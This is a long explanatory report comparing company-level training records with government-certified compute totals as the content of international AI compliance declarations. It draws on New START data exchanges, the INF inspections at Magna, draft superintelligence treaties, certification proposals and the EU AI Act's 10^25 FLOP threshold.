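# Company records or government-certified totals in AI compliance declarations

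## What an AI compliance declaration is and who handles it

An AI compliance declaration is a formal report in which a state, under an agreement with other states, sets out facts about AI development on its territory that those states may check. The idea comes from arms control, where governments have for decades exchanged data on the weapons that a treaty limits. An AI declaration would deal mainly with computing power: the specialised chips in a country, the data centres that house them and the large models that developers train on them. The state would submit it to a commission, a joint or international body that receives declarations and deals with doubts about compliance. It is unsettled whether the declaration should contain the records of individual companies or a total that the government calculates from them and certifies.

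If two states each promise not to train AI models above a certain size, each gains from the promise only if the other keeps it, and each has a reason to continue in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has an incentive to defect. The paper argues that without some way to assess each other's compliance, states may be unable to make deals they would both like. Satellites and intelligence services can give a rough picture of a rival's investment in chips and power supply, but they do not reliably show what the chips are computing, so the state that hosts the computation has to supply that information.

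The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief in which independent scientists give their own view and not the UN's, states that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification. A declaration that nobody checks still has some use, because it commits a government to particular figures. Other governments can compare these with satellite images, chip sales and electricity use, and a government that cheats must keep its later figures consistent with its earlier ones. But a declaration cannot reveal a computation that was left out of it. The Board nonetheless expects any scheme to begin with self-reporting, cryptographic audit trails or both, because the more sophisticated checks built into chips would take years to develop and install.

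### Why computing power is the usual yardstick

Ideally, states would declare what their AI systems can do, but methods for looking inside a model are too weak to prove much about it to an outsider. The Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Data and algorithms are no easier to track, since anyone can copy them. Computing power, or compute, is easier to track because it depends on physical hardware. Training a leading model takes large clusters of chips in large buildings, and the amount of compute used has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the Board. A state can count chips, measure their speed and, if necessary, withhold them. Few companies own large numbers of these chips, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

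Compute is a proxy, though, and it may become less reliable over time. Harack and colleagues design their proposals on the assumption that better algorithms will draw far more capability from the same amount of compute, and that developers will be able to spread one large training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If the first assumption holds, a compute limit that looks strict when states sign it may permit dangerous models a few years later. If the second holds, reporting rules would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

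### From the training log to the commission

The unit of account in most discussions is the training run, one continuous computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. Its size is a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Nobody counts these one by one. A developer can estimate them from four quantities:

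total FLOP = number of chips × maximum speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the workload achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The run uses roughly 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% utilisation the total would be 3.1 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 5.2 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the dates would still be very unsure of the total, because the developer measured the utilisation.

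This figure is first recorded in the developer's log, along with data such as hourly chip counts, crashes and restarts, the model's settings, and the curve that shows how fast it learned. The data-centre operator, often a different firm, has its own record of which customer used which machines and how much power they drew. Both are company records, a term that covers data on any one developer or data-centre operator, whether about its chips, its sites or a single run. Detail can first be lost when the developer reports to the national authority (the government office that collects the data). The developer may send its full log, a short summary with the site and dates, or only the number 4.1 × 10^25.

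The national authority receives similar reports from other companies. It can pass them on unchanged, or it can remove the companies' names, merge several sites into one entry or sort the runs into size bands. Suppose it has two more runs on file, of 2.9 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the government adds up all three and declares 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for the year, it has issued a certified total, which is a national sum whose accuracy it vouches for without showing the underlying records. The total leaves out most of the detail, so a reader cannot tell whether it represents three mid-sized runs or one very large one.

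The commission receives the data last, and may circulate all of it to the parties or keep part of it for its own technical staff. A drafter can therefore choose among four points at which to reduce the detail in the data. The choice matters a good deal because a commission with doubts can ask a national authority for logs the authority has kept, but cannot obtain logs that the developer never handed over and has since deleted.

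The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer notifies either its host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips verifies the notice before granting access. If the notice goes to an international body, the national authority could have no role. Because the notice comes before the training run, the recipient has time to object, but it receives only the developer's plan when it might want a measurement of the run.

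### The two positions

The first argument for company records is that a total, such as the 1.0 × 10^26 above, can leave out what the other parties need to know. If an agreement limits the size of single training runs, they can learn almost nothing about compliance from that sum and need a list of runs. Records are also harder to fake than sums. The dates, chip numbers and power use of a run have to fit each other and what other governments know about the site, so a forger must get many entries right at once. Finally, to accept a certified total, the other parties must trust the government whose conduct they want to check. If that government has ordered or tolerated a forbidden run, they cannot rely on its signature.

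Defenders of certified totals answer that treaties bind states, and that a state is responsible for what happens on its territory however it gathers the facts. If the agreement caps a country's overall compute, the total is the figure needed to apply the rule. A total reveals little about any one company, and companies may well report more fully to their own government if they know it won't pass on the details. A government may also refuse to join if it would have to give a rival its leading firms' logs, and a demanding agreement that no state signs produces no declarations. Totals also leave less room for disputes over clerical errors in thousands of entries.

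Both arguments are sound but limited, so most workable designs fall between them. A state might list each run under a code number, or declare totals to everyone while its national authority keeps the logs available in case a commission has a specific doubt.

### Why missiles are easier

AI records belong to companies, whereas the missiles that the United States and Russia listed under New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, were government property that each could count without asking anyone. The Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, calls AI the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. It also finds that the officials who understand advanced models mostly lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation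 in the Commerce Department, examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary arrangements and has no power over their release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. In China, according to the same analysis, many agencies have a stake in the matter, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate models.

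That analysis covers testing models, not counting FLOP, but a national authority for declarations would face the same shortage. It would need the legal power to demand a log and people who can judge whether the log is plausible.

The objects being declared differ too. An inspector can go and see a missile in its silo the day after it is declared, whereas a finished training run leaves behind some files and a model that its owner can copy or move. The files are valuable to competitors because they show how a developer built its product, and to foreign militaries because the same models can serve intelligence and defence work. The UN Board warns that even a location or a compute capacity figure could reveal strategically sensitive information. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

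It can be unclear which country a training run belongs to. Chinese companies have been training models on advanced American chips that they rent in Southeast Asian data centres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. If each state had to declare the compute on its own territory, those runs would appear in the host country's declaration and not in China's.

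### Where matters stand in December 2026

No agreement under which states declare their training compute to one another appears to be in force. As of mid-2026, the Asia Society analysis found only one concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China, the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement followed a first round of official talks in Geneva, which lapsed when the administration in Washington changed. An agreement signed now also could not yet be adequately checked. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

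The Chinese and US governments agreed to resume talks in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from that month, records that the official Chinese announcement left the scope open, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. It also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants reciprocal exchange of safety information and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone.

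U.S. and Chinese delegations discussed AI in September during trade consultations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described this as the first such dialogue. After the summit in Washington that followed, the White House announced a channel for warnings about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. The next meeting was due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry welcomed further exchanges but still favored the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

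In November the results were mostly verbal. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent, before leaving for China, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that Trump announced "joint guardrails" after returning home, but there was no word on what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

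Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The written statements from the talks do not include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work in practice.

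None of these announced results involves a declaration of compute. The incident channel comes nearest, since one government would tell the other about events on its own side, but it would carry warnings after accidents rather than routine reports on training runs that went as planned. The political mood is also currently unfavourable to an international commission. At the same Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department had tightened the rules on advanced chips and on Chinese firms' remote access to them, which Beijing called economic coercion. By early December the two governments were also trading accusations over the treatment of American companies in China, although WPXI still expected the presidents to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

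## What the United States and Russia exchanged under New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. For more than a decade, the two rivals sent each other the kind of declaration that no government yet sends about AI. People who want certified totals for AI can cite the treaty because its data passed only between governments, while people who want company records can cite it because those governments listed every missile. Both are right about the treaty, so it matters what the data contained, how inspectors checked it and who could read it.

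According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A missile counts as deployed when it is in its launcher, which may be a silo, a vehicle or a submarine tube.

Each party could have claimed compliance with these limits by declaring three numbers. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which New START replaced, worked in nearly the same way. Each party used its own method to decide which warheads it had deployed, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate. Neither party could easily check the other's total without knowing what went into it. New START gave both parties the same counting rules and a database that showed where the totals came from.

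### The database behind the totals

The treaty's Protocol, which contains its working rules, sets out the contents of the database in Part Two. The aggregates for the three limits appear near the beginning, and each is the sum of figures in later sections on land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers and space-launch sites. Those sections give the numbers by base and location. A government therefore could not hide ten missiles just by lowering its total, because it also had to leave them out of the figures for a particular base, which inspectors could visit.

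Later sections give the technical characteristics of each type of missile, the dimensions that inspectors use when they measure one, and the features that distinguish variants of a bomber. The final section lists the facilities that are and are not open to inspection, and the airports where inspectors arrive. Marks distinguish deliberate blanks from omissions. One mark shows that a government has no such item, and another shows that the item exists and that the government will supply the data when they become available.

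Every missile and heavy bomber also has a unique identifier, a non-repeating number that inspectors use to match the object to its entry. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* lets the owner choose the technology and the size of the number, but the owner may not change the number afterwards. The number goes on a missile's first stage, with a copy on the missile's canister or container. Once the missile is deployed, another copy goes on or near the launcher, where an inspector can read it without taking anything apart.

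This system is cheap because it needs no tamper-proof tag and no foreign equipment on a nuclear weapon. Its weakness is that the owner applies the numbers. A cheat could paint a false number on an undeclared missile, but an inspector might then find the same number twice, or find one that is not in the database. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* shows that START I, the 1991 treaty between the two countries, required identifiers only for missiles on mobile launchers. New START extended them to bombers and to missiles in silos and on submarines.

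Bombers move around, so the database lists each one under both its home base and its current location. Only the home-base entry counts towards the limits, so a visiting aircraft is not counted twice. AI declarations would face the same problem if, for example, a Chinese company trained a model on chips in Southeast Asia. If each declaration had one field for the location of the chips and another for the developer's home country, both governments could list the run and the commission would still count it once.

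The United States and Russia were willing to list every missile but kept most of their performance data to themselves. The closest thing in the treaty to a training log was telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. The two governments agreed to share it for an equal number of launches, up to five a year in total, and to discuss the number annually.

### When the data were due

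The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each government had to send |
|---|---|
| 45 days after signature | Diagrams of every site open to inspection |
| 45 days after entry into force | The full database, correct as of the day of entry into force, and any missing photographs of weapon types |
| 30 days after the end of each six-month period | A full update, including warhead numbers |
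| 5 days after a change | A notice of most changes to the database |
| 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory | A notice of the departure |

The five-day rule required each government to notify the other of even small changes. If a crew removed a missile from its silo for maintenance, for example, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed, and that had to be reported. These notices kept the database close to current, and an inspector who found an empty silo could check whether a notice explained it. The 48-hour notice told the other side when to watch the factory gate by satellite.

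Warhead numbers were exempt from the five-day rule, and the two countries exchanged them only every six months. Between updates, a government could put more warheads on some missiles without reporting it, though a visiting inspector might find them.

The two countries sent almost all of these messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the government offices that handle such messages. Either side could send extra information if it thought this would increase confidence. Receiving the first set of data did not mean accepting it as correct, so a government could question the data later without its earlier silence counting against it. It could raise the question with the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that dealt with disputes under the treaty. The US State Department counted about 25,000 notifications and more than 300 inspections by early 2023.

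### How an inspector tested an entry

Each government could carry out up to ten Type One inspections a year at the other's bases for deployed missiles, ballistic missile submarines or bombers. It could also carry out up to eight Type Two inspections a year. These covered places where non-deployed weapons were kept, such as storage sites and repair plants, and sites where the other side had converted or destroyed weapons. They could also cover a facility that the other side had removed from its list, to make sure that nobody was using it again.

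A team landed at an agreed airport and had up to four hours to name the type of inspection and the site. The hosts then restricted movement at the site so that nobody could remove a missile before the inspectors arrived. If the team wanted to go straight on to another site, the hosts had to get it there within 24 hours of the team naming it. The site diagrams that made these visits practical were drawn to scale and showed every structure meant for missiles or bombers, including the outlines and vehicle entrances of any underground ones.

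A visit to a missile base began with a briefing in which the hosts stated how many warheads each deployed missile carried. These figures were too detailed for the regular database, and the hosts gave them only to the visiting inspectors. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it with covers over its reentry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The inspectors counted the warheads by the shapes under the covers, which kept the warheads' design secret.

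If the hosts said an object on the missile was ballast or a decoy, the inspectors could test it with radiation detectors. They compared their count with the briefing and read the missile's identifier. They also read the identifiers of all non-deployed missiles at the site and looked for any the hosts had not declared.

A single visit tested only a small sample. But the hosts had to declare a number for each missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, so any false number risked being discovered. Testing a national total of 1,549 warheads directly would have been much harder, because inspectors would have had to open every missile in the country.

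Inspection teams could visit declared and formerly declared facilities, but had no right to search a place that had never been declared. To detect secret sites, each government relied on its satellites and other intelligence. The treaty prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or concealing weapons from them.

START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads instead of counting the warheads on individual missiles. Every missile of a given type counted as carrying that number, even if it carried fewer. New START kept this method only for bombers. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so an actual count would have given zero. The negotiators compromised on one warhead per bomber.

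### Who could read it

Article VII of the treaty allowed either government to publish both countries' totals for the three limits, along with anything about its own forces. Publishing anything else it had learned from the other side through the treaty required agreement in the commission. The treaty stated this restriction separately for geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams. The public therefore received totals, the other government received lists by base and by item, and only visiting inspectors heard how many warheads sat on each missile.

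Outsiders could see much more under START I. Between 1994 and 2009, the two governments published aggregates twice a year, drawn from a far longer document with data on each type of weapon and each facility. The United States released that document to anyone who asked but did not publish it. Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, reports in *New START Data Exchange* that he was told Russia objected to publication. Writing after the first exchange under the new treaty, he quoted a US official who had told him that "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release."

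Kristensen considered this a step backwards because other nuclear states would be slower to join future agreements if they could see less. The totals appeared later, but New START still gave the public less detail than START I had, even though it gave the two governments more detail on individual missiles. The drafter of an AI agreement can likewise require a detailed declaration without publishing it, though countries outside the agreement would have to take much of it on trust.

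### How the exchange ended

The United States and Russia stopped inspections before they stopped exchanging data. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection, under a clause meant for exceptional cases. In November it called off a commission meeting that was supposed to discuss the problem.

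Russia's last declared totals, for 1 September 2022, were 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,549 warheads (one below the limit), and 759 launchers and bombers.

On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. His government promised to stay within the three limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it sent no more New START data. The US government called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its half-yearly data in return. From June it also stopped telling Russia about changes in the status and location of its missiles and bombers, held back telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It continued to announce launches, and in May it published its three totals, as the treaty allowed.

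American officials now had to judge Russian compliance from the outside. In its annual reports to Congress, the State Department still concluded that Russia was likely under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the limit throughout 2024, but thought Russia had probably been close to it and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

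This loss of precision is expected, because satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, since they are large, but cannot detect how many warheads are inside a missile. If Russia had added one warhead to each of 50 missiles after its last declaration, its total would have risen from 1,549 to 1,599 while the number of missiles stayed the same. The United States could probably still have noticed a very large build-up, because it would have required a lot of activity at many bases, but it could no longer determine whether Russia had added a few dozen warheads.

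An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, since satellites do not show what the chips in a data centre are computing.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the two governments had used the one five-year extension it allowed. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include a return to inspections or data exchange. An AI agreement could end the same way, so its drafters should decide in advance who keeps the data after a suspension.

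### How far the precedent applies to AI companies

Defenders of government-certified totals can cite New START as a precedent for having governments, rather than companies, do the reporting. No missile manufacturer sent anything to Moscow, and each government was responsible for its own declaration. An AI agreement could likewise leave all the reporting to national authorities.

Under New START, the United States and Russia did not ask each other to accept totals alone, which counts against using government-certified totals in AI declarations. A state can certify a list as easily as a total, and a list gives inspectors something to check. But the New START lists were fairly limited in detail. Each entry recorded a missile's existence, its type and where it was based, but not how to build it. The AI equivalent would be a list of training runs with a code number, site, dates and FLOP figure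 for each. The treaty is a much weaker precedent for sending another government the full training log.

The rules for bombers also suggest a way to do without some of that log. The run in the previous section used 20,000 chips for 60 days. At the developer's measured utilisation of 40%, that came to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could assume that every chip ran at full speed and count the run as 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The commission would then need only the number of chips, their type and the dates. Developers would reasonably object that the rule overstated their runs by a factor of two and a half, but negotiators could set the limit higher to allow for it.

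New START is least helpful on the question of ownership, because the missiles it listed belonged to governments. Private contractors build the missiles in the United States, but a new missile became subject to the treaty only when it first left the production facility, so the treaty never settled what a contractor had to reveal about its work. AI has no equivalent point, because a developer may train, store and use a model in the same data centre, and the activity that an AI agreement limits takes place there.

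The negotiators tended to avoid inspections that might have exposed sensitive technology. For example, the database lists a submarine under overhaul at its home base, even while it is in a shipyard. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says they did this to keep inspectors out of shipyards, where the owners could not adequately protect equipment and technology. They accepted the gap because satellites can generally keep track of submarines. Inspecting a data centre would also risk exposing secrets, but satellites are a much poorer substitute for inspections there.

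The older Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 comes somewhat closer to the AI case. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To make sure production did not restart, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a Soviet state plant, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where Hercules, a private company, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

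Magna shows that a private owner can operate a plant for years with foreign inspectors at its gates. The plant continued to make motors for other missiles. But the inspectors could only watch the perimeter and check outgoing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. They had no general right to enter the production buildings or read the company's files. Anything too small to contain a missile could leave uninspected, which protected most of the company's secrets by default.

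Inspectors cannot check a training run by the size of what leaves the site. A finished model can leave a data centre over a cable, so checking lorries at the gate would reveal little. Hercules also depended on government contracts for its missile work, which gave the US government strong leverage over it. Many AI developers earn most of their money from private customers, so a government that wanted their records for a declaration would probably need a law requiring them to keep and hand over those records.

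## What AI treaty proposals and the EU AI Act ask companies to report

Several groups of researchers have drafted or outlined AI agreements, and they differ widely on how much of a company's records an international agency should see. In the most detailed proposals, the agency reads the code for a training run before the run begins, while in the least detailed one it studies a country's laws and regulators and may never see a company's data. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but the European Union already requires AI companies to report on their largest models to a supranational body, so treaty drafters can also study a working law.

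### Reporting a run before it starts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The draft treaty would therefore stop progress towards superintelligence. Its writers warn that they are not policymakers and that many of their numbers are guesses.

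The draft requires no report for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run to a new International Superintelligence Agency before training starts. The draft bans larger runs. For post-training, which is further training of an existing model, the ban begins at 10^23 FLOP. The example run of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the first section would be about 41 times the main limit.

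Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty proposal requires each report to include all training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the data, with a log of that access and safeguards against copying. The agency can ask for any other document and can refuse the training run if it is not shown enough. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline repeatedly and the state can appeal. During the run, the agency can monitor it, request saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

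The state submits these reports even when a private company does the training. A treaty can therefore make governments responsible for reporting, as New START did, and still give the agency company records. Those who favor certified totals need some other reason to leave out the detail in those records.

The draft also closes two loopholes in the counting. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might claim these operations should count for less. The draft counts either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It defines a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning and large searches for the best settings, so a developer could not leave these out by calling them experiments.

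The article's weakness is that it requires developers to describe the training run only in advance. The agency may ask for more, but nobody has to file a closing report with the actual dates, chip numbers and FLOP. A drafter who borrows the article should probably add this requirement, because otherwise the agency has only its own monitoring to compare with the developer's estimate.

### Who reads the code

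In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a revised version of this plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the thresholds and much of the wording but gives the United States and China far more control. It replaces the agency with a "Coalition Technical Body" under a council that initially has only those two members.

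| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 members, who decide most matters by majority | The United States and China, who must agree; others may join later |
| Contents of a run report | Training code and a FLOP estimate, with supervised access to data | Training code, training data and a FLOP estimate |
| Permission to start | From the agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as consent | Written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
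| Other readers | None, unless the agency finds a violation | The US and Chinese governments |

The secrecy rule in If Anyone Builds It would suit a company that fears foreign competitors, but suspicious governments would have to trust the agency to recognise a violation in records they could not read themselves. The agency would give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves only after it found a violation. A government with doubts could also ask the other state for an explanation, due within five days of that state acknowledging the question, and then go to the council. The council would have to provide "appropriate information in its possession", but the draft leaves open whether this could include a run report.

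Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to trust each other too little for that arrangement. Under their agreement, each government verifies compliance itself, using its intelligence services, and the technical body must pass on everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this includes any copies of a model that the body has requested. Both governments could therefore receive a French developer's model, while France would have no matching right to see American or Chinese reports.

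The agreement gives companies some protection. Inspectors may read the code and data at the training site but may not take data or storage devices away. The agreement therefore requires more than the earlier draft, but companies don't have to send all of their code and data elsewhere. Inspectors can still remember what they read, and the paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks.

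Both texts can ask for code partly because their other rules would make much of that code less valuable. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would also allow reported runs to use only techniques from an approved list, and they would restrict research into better ones. Companies would then have fewer new methods to hide. The same reporting article would cover much more valuable secrets in an agreement that permitted frontier training, so its drafters could not simply copy the article and raise the threshold.

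### Declaring the chips and what they do

The two texts also require a register of chips. Within 120 days of entry into force, each state must list every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. States must update it at least every 90 days, twice as often as New START required for its full database.

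The required fields do not include the owner's name. The location of a large data centre will usually reveal who operates it, but a tenant that rents chips there could remain unnamed. States must also announce any planned transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the agency a chance to watch the transfer, while Scher and colleagues let their technical body refuse it.

The 16-chip figure was chosen to fit the training thresholds. At 50% utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore use unregistered chips to complete a run that should have been reported, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

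A register does not show what the chips are computing. *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists methods for finding out, including inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and declarations of workloads. The data-centre operator, not the state, makes these declarations. The agency could check a declaration by running the same work again at its own facility. That would normally require the code and the data, so operators may have to reveal more for this than for any other request in the treaty.

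If the agency cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, so an operator cannot protect its records by refusing all the methods. However, a note to the article asks for checks narrow enough that the agency does not see military secrets or user data. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites, such as the data centres of intelligence agencies, to have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. They concede that other parties might see this as unfair.

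### A less demanding start

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They describe a possible route to it in an appendix, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In it, the United States and China would begin by tracking chips and AI research and making limited declarations about them.

In the second stage, the two governments would exchange confidential annual disclosures about what the paper calls high-consequence AI systems. The disclosures would cover each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not algorithms or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Each government would also notify the other before major training runs. Meanwhile, other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have above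 agreed thresholds. The limits on training and the accompanying code reports would come only after the United States and China had tested ways of checking chip use.

This sequence is more useful to a drafter today than the full agreement. The yearly disclosures are nearly as detailed as New START's lists. The voluntary counts are close to certified totals, although they cover sites and models rather than FLOP. The sequence also suggests a reason to choose formats that can be extended. For instance, if the first declarations gave each system a code number, governments could add fields later without starting a new database.

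### Certifying a country's regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not firms or AI projects, and would leave company records with national regulators. Participating states would first agree on minimum standards for advanced AI, and each would then write them into its own law. National regulators would deal with local companies, for example by licensing them or having outsiders audit their models. The international body would examine the result and decide whether to certify the country.

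The model comes from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which reviews how well governments oversee aviation but leaves them to supervise individual airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering.

A country without a certificate would lose trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods that incorporate its AI, and they could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Normally states must act together to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the job to others. Under this proposal, every member's law would already require the punishment, so states would have to coordinate to avoid imposing it.

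In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say a country might fail, for example, because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them. The body can judge the rules from published laws. To judge enforcement, it would presumably need to see the regulator's staffing and budget, its record of inspections and penalties, and perhaps a sample of case files with the company names removed, but it would not routinely need to see a training log.

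In this scheme, the international body vouches for the government's regulation, not for a total, and the process may not involve any number. Neither this scheme nor the two treaty drafts would have a state report a single national sum of training compute. If an agreement capped that sum, its drafters would have to add a requirement to report it.

Trager and colleagues argue that keeping firms and foreign officials apart would reassure countries that have leading developers and do not want their technology to spread. Domestic regulators could also respond quickly to violations. The plan still leaves some room for company data, since the body could offer to monitor firms for states that lack the capacity. The report also recommends exploring a register of who owns AI chips, with a unique identifier for each chip. It warns that states might try to use a monitoring body to gain access to leading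 developers' technology.

For an agreement between the United States and China, however, certification has serious gaps. It excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which is the AI each side would have most reason to worry about. The trade penalty is also much less credible against either country than against a small one, because states that imposed it would lose access to many of the leading AI products and suppliers. Certification seems better suited to spreading common safety rules among trading partners.

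Certification leaves companies to their own regulators, which does not solve the problem of a government that helps a company cheat. Trager and Harack have since worked on this gap. In their later study of verification, discussed in the first section, they examine how states could assess each other's compliance directly, including what runs in data centres. They have not necessarily abandoned certification.

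### Detailed records that stay confidential

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on models, data and code as well as compute, so the declarations could be about as detailed as those in the treaty drafts. But much of the checking would rely on technology, to try to keep the contents from the other side. The methods include certificates that chips issue for their own workloads, devices that tap network cables, and rerunning part of a declared computation. Whistleblower programmes would add a human source of information.

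A drafter who chooses this route has to plan for the period before the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible. They remained hopeful because greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace those solutions, though it would also expose more to the inspectors. An agreement signed soon might therefore promise companies confidentiality in the long run but begin with foreign inspectors in their data centres. It should specify which inspections will end once a technical check works.

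### What the EU already collects

Most governments do not yet use compute to decide which AI models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, of the twenty it studied, only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold. Most of the others rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. A national authority in one of those countries might need a new law before it could collect FLOP figures for a declaration.

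The EU AI Act of 2024 has such a trigger. It applies to providers, the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers deal directly with the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Those based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. American providers therefore already owe training records to a foreign public authority.

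The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. The example run would exceed the threshold at 30%, 40% or 50% utilisation. The Act adds up all the compute used to train a model, so two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model would also exceed it. The treaty drafts set their limits for each run, which gives developers a reason to divide training into stages.

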